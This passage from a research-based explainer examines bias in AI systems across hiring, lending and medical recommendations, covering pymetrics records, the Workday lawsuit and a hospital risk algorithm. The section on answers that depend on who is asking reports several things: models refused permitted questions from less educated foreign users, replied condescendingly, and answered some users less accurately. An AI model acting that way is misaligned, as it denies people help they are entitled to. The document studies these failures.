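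The researchers attribute this to a trade-off between exploration (trying an option to learn about it) and exploitation (repeating what has already worked). Suppose every candidate has an 80% chance of succeeding as a doctor, and a model always picks from the group with the highest success rate so far. It tries a Tufa, who fails, and then an Aima, who succeeds. The Tufa success rate is now 0% and the Aima rate is 100%. Later failures can lower the Aima rate but never to zero, so the model will never try another Tufa because of that one failure. It also won't try a Reku or a Weki unless something prompts it to test a group with no record.

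A more capable model may track past results better and follow them more strictly, which would explain why capability made the problem worse. Removing stereotypes from the training text would not prevent this bias, because no text about the Tufa existed. The risk is greatest for systems that learn from the outcomes of their own choices, such as an agent that keeps a record of earlier hires. A screening tool that judges each application separately, with no memory, would not develop a bias this way.

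An employer would also find the mistake hard to notice. In the example, the Aima doctors succeed 80% of the time, as often as doctors from all four groups would have. The company therefore has no reason to reconsider based on its results, and it has had only one Tufa doctor to compare them with.

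## Experiments on age, income and schooling

A name can signal race and sex, but it indicates age poorly and wealth only roughly. Researchers studying bias against older or poorer people therefore need other signals, such as a graduation year or a line about a patient's income. Each of these also conveys information other than age or wealth, and in studies of age the choice of signal can reverse the result.

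### Signals of age

The simplest method is to ask a model for its opinion. *BiasLab* (2026) gave ten models the statement that organisations benefit more from hiring younger workers than older ones, and its reverse. Nine leaned towards older workers, most of them slightly. The strongest lean, from Llama 4 Maverick, is hard to interpret because that model rejected both statements.

The opinions a model expresses may not match the decisions it makes. In *White Men Without Degrees Receive the Lowest Ratings from Large Language Models*, Chupilkin (2026) had 18 models rate applicants from 0 to 100 for a loan, a job interview and a rented flat. Each request described the applicant as "young" or "old" and stated their sex, race, citizenship and level of education, with everything else kept the same. Old applicants scored about 0.4 points lower than young ones for the loan and the job interview,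 with no clear difference for the flat.

Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona (2026), in *Monocultural Biases*, indicated age by the year of graduation from college, which recruiters see on real applications. Real applications don't describe anyone as "old", and the word could mean 60 or 85. The researchers invented two candidates for each of 760 vacancies and asked a model which one to call back. They then varied one candidate's name and graduation year, using 2013 to 2026 for a younger applicant and 1990 to 2003 for an older one. They tested ten model families, each before and after post-training.

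All ten post-trained models chose older applicants less often than younger ones, by 1.2 to 12.7 percentage points. Two similar candidates should each be chosen about half the time, so the largest gap means that younger applicants were chosen roughly 56% of the time and older applicants 44%. The impact ratio is then just under the 0.8 threshold, although that threshold does not apply to age.

Post-training lowered older applicants' chances by 3.6 points on average, with declines in eight of the ten model families. IBM's Granite 4 went from no gap to a gap of 10 points. In the Olmo 3 family, the researchers traced the change to supervised fine-tuning, a stage in which a model learns from example answers. That stage also did the most to make the model choose candidates whose skills and background fitted the job, so a developer could not skip it without losing that improvement.

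Their results for race are relevant to the reversal in the name-swap audits. Before post-training, the Gemma 3 and Granite 4 families chose Black applicants about seven percentage points less often than White ones, and afterwards the gap nearly disappeared. The other eight families showed no average shift. Post-training seems to have mostly removed a racial bias from two model families while creating or worsening an age bias in most.

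The researchers also estimated systemic rejection, which occurs when an applicant is turned down for every position. They used a slightly looser standard, counting applicants whom at least nine of the ten models chose less than half the time. The rate rose from 5.6% before post-training to 17.3% after it, mainly because the post-trained models agreed more about which candidates were better. It was 20.1% among older applicants and 14.5% among younger ones.

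### Age and experience

If an experiment changes only the graduation year, an applicant who graduated in 1995 lists the same work history as one who graduated in 2018. People who graduated earlier have usually done more, so the older applicant seems to have years missing, and a model may be penalising those missing years rather than age.

In *Age and gender distortion in online media and large language models* (2025), Guilbeault, Delecourt and Desikan let experience vary with age and got the opposite result. In June 2024 they had GPT-4o mini write nearly 40,000 résumés for 54 occupations, most of them for a named man or woman, then score each résumé from 1 to 100. Older applicants scored higher, by about 0.04 points per year of age when the occupation and name were the same. Since older applicants tend to have longer careers, the model may have been rewarding experience. Neither experiment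 shows how a model would treat a real 55-year-old, who has both an early graduation date and a long career.

GPT-4o mini also made the women in the résumés 1.6 years younger than the men on average and gave them 0.9 years less relevant experience. When it scored the résumés, extra years helped men more than women. It gave older men the highest scores, but it scored young women above young men.

The model could have learned this pattern almost anywhere online. Guilbeault and colleagues examined nearly 1.4 million images and videos and found that women looked younger than men on every platform. Actresses and other famous women on the film site IMDb were 6.5 years younger on average than the men. US census data show no systematic age difference between women and men at work. The researchers also measured how strongly GPT-2 Large, an early OpenAI model, associated 3,495 social categories, such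 as "intern" and "chairman of the board", with men and with old age. The two associations had a correlation of 0.87. Eight other language models showed similar patterns.

People pick up the same idea from search results. In an experiment with 459 Americans, participants who had found a picture of a woman in an occupation guessed a lower age for its workers than those who had found a picture of a man, by 5.5 years. Participants chose the pictures themselves, so much of that difference may reflect what they already believed. A control group that looked up unrelated pictures also thought workers in female occupations were younger. Looking up pictures of the occupations widened the age gap between female and male occupations by 0.84 years.

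### Schooling and class

Chupilkin's experiment also measured the effect of a degree. The table gives the average differences in points out of 100, with an asterisk where the 95% confidence interval excludes zero.

| Comparison | Loan | Job interview | Flat |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Degree minus no degree | +1.54* | +2.13* | +1.22* |
| Black minus White | +0.94* | +1.14* | +1.62* |
| Women minus men | +0.53* | +0.37* | +0.72* |
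| Old minus young | −0.41* | −0.38* | −0.09 |

Schooling had the largest effect on the loan and interview ratings, although every loan applicant earned $50,000 and had the same credit score. A bank might argue that a degree predicts future earnings, which the experiment cannot test. The ratings also do not show who would have been refused. The average interview score was 94.7, so a two-point difference might not change who advanced if an employer took everyone above 80.

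A forced choice produced a much stronger result in the other direction. Guey, Bougault and colleagues (2026), in *Bias Audits Detect Bias but Disagree on Ranking*, made models choose between two equally qualified candidates from different social classes, with no ties allowed. The models chose the working-class candidate in 273 of 278 decisions, but when they wrote freely, they tended to follow the usual class stereotypes. A model with a very slight preference can choose the same candidate every time, so the 273 decisions show the direction of the preference but not its strength. If ties had been allowed, the models might have shown no preference, as in Vohra and Ravikiran's rankings.

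Bias also varies with the type of judgement. In *SocioEval*, Kumar, Gupta and colleagues (2026) asked 13 models 240 questions that compared people of different classes. The number of biased answers ranged from one to 81 per model. Bias was ten times as common in judgements about lifestyle as in decisions about education. The researchers work for Enkrypt AI, a company that sells AI security tools.

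Wealth is hard to signal because it has no single marker. Researchers use a stated income, a job, an address, a type of insurance or a degree, and each can matter for reasons unrelated to wealth. A label such as "low-income" is also vague, and a model may fill in the details from a stereotype. The label omits the unstable address, gaps between jobs and less polished prose that a poor applicant may have in real life. Race can also act as an unintended signal of class. When *Measuring Stereotype and Deviation Biases in Large Language Models* (2025) asked Claude 3.5 Sonnet to state a person's social status, the model answered "lower-class" for 12% of Black people and 4% of White people.

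### The same emergency with a different income

The largest experiment on income comes from medicine and is described in *Is AI in Medicine Playing Fair?* (2025), a statement from Mount Sinai, the New York hospital system where the researchers worked. Mahmud Omar and colleagues took 1,000 emergency cases and gave each one 32 patient backgrounds without changing the symptoms. Nine language models produced more than 1.7 million recommendations. The models recommended advanced scans such as CT and MRI more often for high-income patients, and more often advised no further tests for low-income patients.

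*AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare*, which reviews the study, adds that the models recommended urgent care, invasive procedures or mental health assessment more often for unhoused patients. The patterns appeared in all nine models and remained statistically significant after correction for the number of tests. However, nine models and 1,000 cases give 9,000 answers to each question for every background, enough to make even a gap of two or three percentage points significant.

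Levartovsky, Omar and colleagues (2025), in *Sociodemographic Bias in Large Language Model–Assisted Gastroenterology*, repeated the exercise in June 2025 with ten models and 100 cases of stomach and bowel complaints. The clearest differences were in referrals for mental health assessment. Compared with patients with no stated background, the odds of a referral were 1.49 times as high for low-income patients, 1.48 times as high for unemployed patients and 1.63 times as high for unhoused Black patients. If a model referred 20% of patients with no stated background, the first of these ratios would mean it referred about 27% of low-income patients. A single OpenAI model wrote all 100 cases. The researchers also did not compare the ten models with one another, so a few models could account for much of the effect.

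Income also affected answers outside the United States. *Potential to perpetuate social biases in health care* tested three Chinese models and found that sex, ethnicity, income and insurance were the main sources of bias, while education mattered less. One model, Qwen, recommended transferring uninsured patients more often.

### When a medical difference is justified

Some differences between patients are good medicine. A scan is worth doing, roughly, when

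p × B > H

where p is the chance that the patient has a condition the scan would find, B is the benefit of finding it, and H is the medical harm of the scan, such as radiation or a false alarm. A patient's background justifies a different decision only if it changes one of these three quantities.

High income does not justify more scans under this test. Poorer people are in worse health on average, which would raise p and favour scanning them more. Homelessness may justify extra urgency, because a patient who has nowhere to recover and may not be able to return for a follow-up gains more from an immediate diagnosis, which raises B. The same reasoning could support some mental health referrals, though a doctor would want a sign of distress as well as knowing that the patient is homeless.

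Researchers can separate the two kinds of difference by holding constant the medical fact behind the label. If a model admits more unhoused patients, for example, they could add to every case that the patient has no safe place to rest after treatment, and then vary only the word "unhoused". If the difference disappears, the model was probably responding to the medical fact, and if it remains, the model is reacting to the label. Researchers can also compare the model's answers to both versions with the judgments of doctors who have not seen the label.

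A doctor might skip an expensive scan to spare a patient the bill, but the patient should have a say in that financial decision. If a model's recommendation omits the scan without disclosing this, the patient loses that choice.

Human doctors also treat poorer patients differently. *Advanced diagnostic imaging utilization during emergency department visits in the United States* covers 139,150 visits between 2008 and 2014. Doctors ordered CT, MRI or ultrasound scans for 21.8% of patients from private homes and 11.9% of homeless patients. The rates were 23.6% for privately insured patients and 17.9% for uninsured ones. These patients came in with different complaints, which may justify some of the gap. Experiments can remove that uncertainty by keeping the medical details of each case the same.

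### Answers that depend on who is asking

In these experiments a model judges applicants or patients, but it can also treat its own users differently. *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users* (Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara, 2024) tested GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3-8B on 1,817 multiple-choice questions about science and common misconceptions. Each question followed a short biography in which the user described their background. On the questions about misconceptions, all three models were less accurate for users with little schooling and for users who wrote imperfect English.

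Claude also refused 10.9% of questions from less educated foreign users, compared with 3.6% when the question came with no biography. In one case it would not tell a Russian villager which type of bomb releases most of its energy as heat, though it answered the same question without the biography. The researchers judged 44% of its refusals to less educated users condescending or mocking, compared with under 1% for highly educated ones.

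The researchers acknowledge that the biographies were caricatures. One user, Jimmy from Texas, "didn't get much schoolin'" and likes to whittle wood. Some of Claude's replies were in broken English and mentioned "my village", as if the model had treated the biography as a role to play. That would still be a failure, but a different one from withholding an answer because the user seems uneducated.

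Adding a biography could also lower accuracy by itself. In one version of the test, Llama answered 88.7% of science questions correctly with no biography, 74.3% for a less educated American and 67.4% for a highly educated one. Comparing each user's score with the score without a biography would make Llama look biased against both. It is fairer to compare two biographies that differ in one trait.

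OpenAI tested a much subtler signal, the user's first name, and found much less bias. In *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots*, Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues (2024) generated new replies to the opening messages of real ChatGPT conversations as if the user had a different name. They covered six OpenAI models, two sexes, four racial groups and 66 common tasks, and used another language model to compare the replies. Accuracy and clarity did not differ significantly by name. Harmful gender stereotypes appeared in fewer than 0.1% of pairs of replies overall. They were most common in stories, where the rate for GPT-3.5-turbo exceeded 2%. Reinforcement learning, a part of post-training, had reduced such biases by a factor of 3 to 12.

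The two studies are compatible. OpenAI changed the user's name but kept the message the same, so its test could not detect whether clumsy English gets worse answers. The test also left out age and wealth. The model that graded the replies agreed closely with human raters on gender but less well on race, which makes the racial results less certain. Outsiders cannot check the figures because the conversations are private.

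All the models in both studies are now old, and the closest newer experiments use different designs. In *Lost in Translation*, Zhou, Lin and Jurgens (2026) took real requests for help with writing, rewrote them at different levels of fluency, and gave them to 34 open-weight models. The models gave substantially worse answers to the least fluent requests. They did not copy spelling mistakes, but they mirrored the user's vocabulary and style of argument, so people who need help because their English is weak get weaker English back.

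*Persona-Augmented Benchmarking* (2025) rewrote standard test questions in the styles of different users. Accuracy on two reading tests varied with the user's education and native language, and accuracy on a programming test varied with education and age. Refusals may have improved more than accuracy. *No for Some, Yes for Others* (2025) reports that newer model families wrongly refuse fewer requests, except for Google's Gemma, whose newer versions refuse more. These results don't show whether current Claude models would still refuse the Russian villager.

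### Combined traits

Claude refused 10.9% of questions from less educated foreigners, but only 3.0% from less educated Americans and 3.8% from highly educated foreigners, both about the same as with no biography. A test of schooling among Americans, or of nationality among highly educated users, would have missed this increase.

Accuracy on the science questions followed the same pattern when Poole-Dayan and colleagues matched the biographies closely. Refusals count as wrong answers here.

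| Claude 3 Opus, correct answers | User from the US | User from Iran |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Highly educated | 94.1% | 94.8% |
| Less educated | 91.7% | 69.3% |

An interaction is the part of a combined effect that the separate effects do not explain. With two traits, researchers calculate it by comparing the effect of schooling in one country with its effect in the other:

interaction = (69.3 − 94.8) − (91.7 − 94.1) = −23.1 points

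When the user had less schooling, accuracy was 2.4 points lower for the American and 25.5 points lower for the Iranian. GPT-4 showed no such pattern in the same test, answering between 95.4% and 96.2% of questions correctly for all four users.

A group can also have the lowest rating without any interaction between its traits. Chupilkin's headline result is that White men without degrees had the lowest average rating of eight groups in all three settings. Being White, being male and lacking a degree each lowered the rating separately. Subtracting half of each effect from the overall average gives 75.8 for the loan, 92.9 for the interview and 86.7 for the flat, close to the actual ratings of 75.9, 92.7 and 86.6. The models therefore seem to have had three small biases that add up in this group, rather than a special bias against it.

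The separate effects of age, sex and income could overstate or understate their combined effect on an older, poorer woman. Guilbeault and colleagues found that age helped women less than men, and the medical studies found that low income changed a patient's care, but none of the experiments described here varied all three traits together. Testing two levels of each trait takes eight versions of every case. It also takes far more data, because an interaction between two traits has twice the standard error of a single trait's effect in the same balanced experiment, so detecting one of equal size requires four times as many answers.

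## Records from hiring software in use

Most experiments described so far tested models on cases researchers had invented or altered. Records from software in use show what happened to real applicants, who differ in many ways besides their names. Vendors seldom release such records. Bommasani and colleagues obtained them from pymetrics, which screened job applicants with online games, and published the first study of one vendor's decisions across many employers. The data cover 4,197,168 applications from 3,372,132 people to 1,746 positions at 156 employers, between December 2018 and December 2022. Under the data agreement, pymetrics could ask the researchers to remove confidential information but could not veto their findings.

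### From games to a recommendation

Applicants played 12 or 16 games that were meant to measure traits such as planning, trust, processing speed and willingness to take risks. For each client, pymetrics trained a model to distinguish at least 50 current employees in the role from random profiles in its database, based on how they played. A model trained this way favours applicants who play like the current staff, whether or not they would do the job better than others.

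A model scored each applicant between 0 and 1 and recommended those who scored above 0.5. The average position received 2,404 applications, and the models recommended 58.2% of them. Employers made the final decision, but Bommasani and colleagues treat "do not recommend" as a rejection, because no recruiter could read that many applications.

Pymetrics did not ask about race in the games, and it tried to remove bias from every model. Outside researchers funded by the company inspected seven models and confirmed that pymetrics had constrained them during training to avoid adverse impact.

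### Pooled and job-level results

The company's researchers had pooled all the applications and found no disparity large enough to prompt scrutiny under US employment law. Bommasani and colleagues got the same result when they pooled the data. The models recommended 52.5% of Black applicants and 58.3% of White applicants, an impact ratio of 0.90, which passes the four-fifths rule.

Pooling can hide a disparity because different groups apply for different jobs. In this invented example, a vendor screens for two positions:

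| | Black applicants recommended | White applicants recommended | Impact ratio for Black applicants |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Warehouse job | 560 of 800 (70%) | 350 of 500 (70%) | 1.00 |
| Finance job | 60 of 200 (30%) | 250 of 500 (50%) | 0.60 |
| Both jobs together | 620 of 1,000 (62%) | 600 of 1,000 (60%) | 1.00 |

The finance model fails the four-fifths rule by a wide margin, and neither model favours Black applicants. The pooled figures still look fair because most Black applicants applied for the job that is easier to get. Pooling can also create a disparity that no single position has, if one group applies mostly to selective jobs.

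The test in US guidelines applies to each job separately, so Bommasani and colleagues repeated the analysis for every position with at least 30 applicants who reported their race. They applied the Benjamini–Hochberg correction because they ran hundreds of tests.

| Group | Pooled selection rate | Positions tested | Positions with adverse impact | Share of the group's applications that went to those positions |
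| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Black | 52.5% | 772 | 82 (10.6%) | 25.9% |
| Asian | 53.3% | 883 | 47 (5.3%) | 14.7% |
| Hispanic | 56.8% | 748 | 6 (0.8%) | 1.6% |
| White | 58.3% | 877 | 4 (0.5%) | 0.8% |

Without the correction, 136 positions (17.6%) showed adverse impact on Black applicants. The researchers note that the uncorrected figure may matter as much for enforcement as the corrected one, since a regulator can choose to investigate a single employer.

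The 25.9% in the table is a share of applications. *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection*, a summary of the study by Stanford's AI institute (HAI), wrongly gives it as a share of Black applicants. The share of applicants is higher, at 30.7%, because some people applied to several positions and were counted if at least one application was affected. The summary also says the tools "increase racial bias", but the study cannot establish this because it has no record of how the same employers would have chosen without them.

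The affected positions drew about 490 applications each from Black applicants, more than twice the average. Part of the reason is that a gap of a given size is more likely to be statistically significant in a larger sample, so some positions with fewer applicants may have had gaps just as large.

If the software had recommended Black applicants for the affected positions at the same rate as the most selected group, another 11,513 of their applications would have advanced. That is 29% of Black applicants' applications to those positions, so the average gap there was far wider than the six percentage points in the pooled figures. For Asian applicants, the shortfall was 29,320 applications.

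The researchers compared each group with whichever group had the highest rate, which could exaggerate these results because the highest of several rates is partly high by luck. But such luck cannot explain most of the 10.6% for Black applicants, because the same method found adverse impact in only 0.8% of positions for Hispanic applicants, with a similar number of applications.

After correction, 16.7% of computing and mathematical positions showed adverse impact on Black applicants, compared with 3.1% of sales positions. Sex alone made little difference, with adverse impact on women in 1.75% of positions and on men in 0.1%. The researchers also divided applicants into eight groups by race and sex and compared each group with the one selected at the highest rate. By this stricter comparison, 44% of Black women's applications and 35% of Black men's went to positions with adverse impact on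 their group.

Human employers also produce such disparities. Bommasani and colleagues cite the audit of Fortune 500 companies by Kline, Rose and Walters, which found discrimination against distinctively Black names at 7% of positions. The 7% and 10.6% figures do not show that the software was worse, because the audit compared fictitious applicants with equal qualifications, while the pymetrics records compare real people whose performance in the games differed.

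### Rejected by every position

When two employers use the same vendor, an applicant rejected by one has less reason to hope that the other will judge differently. Bommasani and colleagues measured how often systemic rejection occurred in the pymetrics data.

Some people will fail everywhere by bad luck, so the researchers calculated how many to expect if the decisions were independent. If a person applies to k positions with selection rates s1 to sk, the chance of no recommendation at all is:

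baseline = (1 − s1) × (1 − s2) × … × (1 − sk)

If each position independently selected 58.2% of applicants, someone who applied to four would have a 3% chance of being rejected from all four (0.418⁴). The actual share was 10%. When the researchers calculated the baseline from each position's own selection rate instead of the average, systemic rejection still exceeded it for every number of applications they examined. Only 522 people applied to exactly ten positions, and 4% of them (about 21 people) were rejected from all ten. Most applicants (84%) applied only once.

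The researchers found 42 models in use at more than one employer, and an applicant gets the same score each time the same model judges them. But few people applied to two employers that shared a model, so most of the excess must have another source. The software company reused a person's game results for 330 days, and different models may have given similar weight to the same results. One poor performance could therefore hurt a person's applications for almost a year.

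The researchers used data from the Fortune 500 audit as an example of independent screening. Systemic rejection there closely matched the baseline, and they suggest that the excess may be distinctive to centralised screening. The comparison is weaker than it looks because the audit's designers made their fictitious résumés about equally appealing, so no applicant was consistently strong or weak. Real applicants differ in ability, and one who lacks the skills for a type of job could be rejected by ten unconnected employers that all judged correctly. Bommasani and colleagues acknowledge that they had no measure of applicants' quality and that this affects their finding on systemic rejection. It does not affect the finding of adverse impact, because that finding requires no such measure.

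### If everyone applied everywhere

The people whom every model rejected may simply have applied for the wrong jobs. Nobody could check this with human recruiters, because employers don't assess people who never apply, but a stored model can score anyone. The researchers drew 1,000 applicants at random and had pymetrics score them with 495 models, which produced usable results for 939 people.

No one was rejected by all 495 models, and even the least successful person was recommended by 52. But nobody can apply to every job, since jobs are spread over different cities, occupations and years. A more realistic analysis included only models linked to a person's actual applications. If someone applied to position A, and other applicants to A had also applied to B, then B's model counted as one that person might plausibly have faced. This raised the average number of models per person from 1.23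 to 145.

The researchers then sampled different numbers of models from each person's list. An applicant needed 25 applications to bring the risk of systemic rejection below 0.1%, compared with 10 if the decisions had been independent. A recommendation only brings an application to a recruiter's attention, so getting an interview would take even more applications.

### Whether different screeners would exclude fewer people

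*Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (Hedden and Raghavan, 2026) disputes the conclusion that employers should use different software from one another. It argues that software does not determine how many jobs there are. If 100 people compete for 90 jobs, ten will not get one, however employers choose among them.

A small example based on theirs has three candidates, Ana, Ben and Cal, and two firms that each hire one person. If both firms rank them Ana, Ben, Cal, the first hires Ana, the second hires Ben, and Cal gets no job. If the second firm instead uses its own software, which ranks them Ana, Cal, Ben, the first firm still hires Ana, but the second hires Cal, and Ben gets no job. Using different software changes who is excluded without reducing the number. A person can come second in every ranking and still get no job if each firm's first choice is someone different.

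Hedden and Raghavan apply the same reasoning to whole groups. If every available algorithm ranked some group at the bottom, sharing one would certainly shut a group out, while using several might not. If no algorithm were that biased, sharing one could not exclude an entire group, but using several still could if their rankings happened to combine badly. They think neither assumption is clearly more realistic. They also argue that a shared algorithm makes discrimination easier to detect. The pymetrics study supports this, since its researchers could examine 156 employers through one company's records.

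The argument is about jobs, but the pymetrics data record who passed a screening stage. Different models with a fixed cut-off of 0.5 could give more people at least one recommendation. Hedden and Raghavan reply that passing a screen is often worth little to someone who doesn't get the job, but concede that an interview can bring practice and confidence.

Their example also covers only one round of hiring. People who lose their jobs search repeatedly, and if every firm shares a ranking, the same people may come last each time. If firms used varied software, different people would be more likely to come last. Shared software could therefore concentrate long unemployment on fewer people, even if the total number out of work were the same. Hedden and Raghavan are more persuaded by the objection that a single algorithm uses less information than many do together. They are unsure whether it is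 feasible for an employer to combine many algorithms into one, though it is possible in principle.

### Limits of the pymetrics records

Only 40.2% of applicants reported their race. Bommasani and colleagues expect their count of affected applicants and positions is too low, because they had to leave out applicants with no recorded race and positions where too few applicants reported theirs. The measured gaps could be too large or too small if applicants who reported their race performed differently from those who did not.

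The researchers also applied an American legal standard to a worldwide dataset. Only 16% of applicants gave the United States as their country, more than half gave none, and London was the most common city. Many of the positions with adverse impact may therefore fall outside US law. Even where US law applies, adverse impact is only a reason to investigate. The researchers could not tell whether the models picked good employees, or whether a less discriminatory method would have served the employers equally well.

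The models scored games instead of reading résumés, and they were not language models, so the records are a poor guide to how a current chatbot would screen applicants. The company also tried to remove bias, so a vendor that did not might have larger disparities.

The records are consistent with the name-swap audits, which often found small or reversed gaps. A pymetrics model received no names, so such an audit would have found no gap. Its disparities came from differences in how people played the games, or in how much weight the model gave each way of playing. A language model unaffected by names could produce disparities in the same way.

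### The case against Workday

Some job applicants are trying to uncover disparities like these through the courts. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, sued the software company Workday in February 2023. He alleges that he applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that use its screening tools and was rejected every time. Some rejections came within hours, according to *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (2026), a summary of a Reuters report by Columbus' BIN 1230. His résumé lists Morehouse College, which the plaintiffs regard as a possible proxy for race. The plaintiffs also cite testimony that employers received more than 356 million applications through Workday's recruiting software in 2024.

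Workday supplies the software but does not hire the applicants, so the court first had to decide whether anti-discrimination law could apply to it. Akin Gump's *Court Allows Discrimination Claims Against AI Hiring Tool to Proceed* (2026) explains that the court declined to treat Workday as an employment agency but accepted that it could be an "agent" of the employers, because they had plausibly delegated rejecting and advancing candidates to it. Judge Rita Lin rejected the claims that Workday had intended to discriminate. The plaintiffs are now pursuing disparate-impact claims over race, sex, age and disability.

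The age claim has gone furthest. The *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (2025), issued in May 2025 by the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, allowed applicants aged 40 and over to join the case as a group. Workday has argued that the federal age statute does not protect job applicants from disparate impact, and HR Dive reports that the company could cite decisions by two federal appeals courts. Judge Lin let the claim proceed. In July 2026 the court refused to allow an immediate appeal on the question, according to Mealey's *Interlocutory Appeal Denied In AI Hiring Age Bias Collective Lawsuit* (2026).

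The ruling of 22 June 2026 was narrower than some accounts suggest. Its main effect, according to the lawyers Maatman, Brown and Underwood in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday’s Motion*, was to let the claims of race, sex and age discrimination under California law proceed. Workday had argued that this law could not cover people who lived and applied for jobs outside California. Lin held that it could, because the plaintiffs alleged that Workday designed and ran its tools from its California headquarters. She also allowed a claim that the tools detect illness through proxies such as medical leave. She dismissed a claim of bias against Asian Americans, but only because the plaintiffs had added it without permission.

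None of these rulings establishes that the software discriminates. On a motion to dismiss, the judge assumes that the allegations are true and asks whether the alleged conduct would be illegal. Bussing, in *What the Court Actually did in Mobley v. Workday*, calls such a motion "basically a legal 'So what?'" The 2025 order on age also used a lenient standard, close to plausibility, and its only direct effect was to let applicants receive notice of the case and join it. To win, the plaintiffs must still prove that the tools caused a significant disparity.

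Workday denies discriminating. It says its technology "looks only at job qualifications, not protected traits", according to Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026). A tool that ignores protected traits can still have a disparate impact, as the pymetrics models show. Workday also says that it rigorously tests its products for harm to protected groups, but the plaintiffs cannot check the results. In May 2026 a magistrate judge let the company withhold its bias-testing data under attorney–client privilege because its lawyers had curated the data, as Maatman, Brown and Underwood report in *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing*.

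In September 2026 the plaintiffs asked Lin to certify the case as a class action. Workday opposed this in November and asked her to break up the age group, which more than 15,000 people had joined. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarises both filings. Workday argues that there is no evidence its AI features scored most of these people, since each employer decides whether to switch the features on. It adds that the plaintiffs' expert gave no opinion on causation, and did not analyse age because the data the parties exchanged did not include it.

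Workday also argues that the plaintiffs reported the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from the 112 employers that had enabled a challenged feature and from nearly 500 that had not. This is weak evidence, because most applications to large employers end in rejection or silence whatever software the employer uses. A better test would compare each group's rejection rate at the same employers before and after they enabled the features. Lin will hear both motions on 9 March 2027. If she breaks up the group suing over age discrimination, its members would have to sue individually.

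The pymetrics study is not direct evidence in this case. Mobley's complaint alleged that Workday's tools integrate pymetrics, but Workday replied in court that the tool in question only connects employers to other companies' AI. In its November filing, Workday names three other features as the ones challenged, which match résumés to job postings, measure how well applications fit a vacancy, and find past applicants for recruiters.

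### New York City's bias audits

A law can also require employers to produce this evidence without a lawsuit. New York City's Local Law 144, passed in 2021, requires an independent audit that uses impact ratios to measure bias in automated hiring tools. Employers that break the law face penalties of up to $1,500 per violation per day, according to *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* (Mills, 2026).

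The audits have revealed less than the law intended, partly because employers can decide for themselves whether it covers them. Bommasani and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Lucas Wright and others that calls the result "null compliance". If an employer publishes no audit, an outsider cannot tell whether it has broken the law or decided that the law doesn't cover its software. Employers that expect bad results have the most reason to decide they are exempt, so the published audits probably make hiring software look fairer than it is.

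The audit method under Local Law 144 can hide disparities even when an employer complies. The city's rules allow a vendor to give the auditor data from several employers, and the official example appears to merge all of it before calculating the ratios. An audit of pymetrics done this way would report the ratio of 0.90 for Black applicants and no adverse impact, although Bommasani and colleagues found that 82 positions in the same records fail the test.

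The researchers recommend testing each position separately, which would require a new rule and better records. They had more than four million applications but could test fewer than half of the 1,746 positions for adverse impact on Black applicants, because the rest had too little data on race.

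## Why the harm falls on poorer and minority people

The pymetrics records show a clear racial disparity but not its cause, because they include nothing about applicants' lives outside the games. Researchers, reporters and courts have examined models used in medicine, credit, welfare, housing and policing more closely. The causes differ from case to case, so a remedy for one would do little about another.

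### A target that hides need

American hospitals run programmes that give patients with complex illnesses dedicated nurses and extra appointments. Places are expensive, so hospitals use predictive models to help choose patients. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined one widely used model at a large academic hospital, using data on 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients, all of whom had insurance. The hospital automatically put forward patients who scored above the 97th percentile and asked doctors to consider those above the 55th.

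The developer trained the model to predict each patient's medical spending over the next year, reasonably assuming that sicker patients cost more. The model did not receive the patient's race, but among patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, Black patients cost $1,801 less a year. Someone who can't get time off work, or who distrusts doctors, has fewer appointments and smaller bills, so the model predicts lower spending and rates their need for help as lower.

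Suppose each chronic illness adds $2,000 to a year's spending. Care for a White patient with four illnesses then costs $8,000, while care for a Black patient with four costs about $1,800 less, or $6,200. Even if the model predicted every bill perfectly, the Black patient would need nearly five illnesses to get the same score. The real gap was similar, with Black patients at the 97th percentile of scores averaging 4.8 chronic illnesses and White patients 3.8.

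Some common fairness tests would have missed this. The scores were roughly calibrated for spending. At the median score, later spending was $5,147 for Black patients and $4,995 for White patients. Selection rates would have suggested a bias in favour of Black patients, because the top 3% of scores included about 4.5% of Black patients' yearly records and 2.8% of White patients'. Obermeyer and colleagues found the problem only when they compared the scores with how ill patients were.

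The researchers then simulated a correction by replacing healthier White patients above the cut-off for automatic selection with sicker Black patients below it, until the two groups were equally ill at the cut-off. This raised the Black share of automatically selected patients from 17.7% to 46.5%. The study's abstract describes these figures as the percentage of Black patients who would receive help, but they are the percentage of selected patients who are Black. The simulation also used patients' actual illnesses, which a model would have to predict.

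The more realistic estimate came from training new models on different targets, again without race. The table describes the 3% of patients with the highest scores from each model.

| Target | Black share of the group | Group's share of all spending | Group's share of all active chronic conditions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Total spending | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable spending (emergencies and hospital stays) | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
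| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

When the model predicted illness instead of spending, the share of Black patients among those it selected nearly doubled. The new model was worse at finding patients with high medical costs but better at finding sick patients, which is closer to the programme's purpose.

The developer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million insured patients and confirmed the bias. At equal scores, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients. Predicting a combination of health and spending reduced this excess by 84%, to 7,758. These results come from existing records, so they do not show that patients became healthier.

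### Records that reveal less about some borrowers

Credit scores have a more suitable target, since they predict whether a borrower will fail to repay, but some people's records contain little to predict from. The economists Blattner and Nelson (2021) studied a widely used score, VantageScore 3.0, in *How Costly is Noise?*, using credit records for 50 million Americans. Lenders never learn whether a rejected mortgage applicant would have repaid, so the researchers checked whether rejected applicants fell behind on other debts, such as credit cards and car loans.

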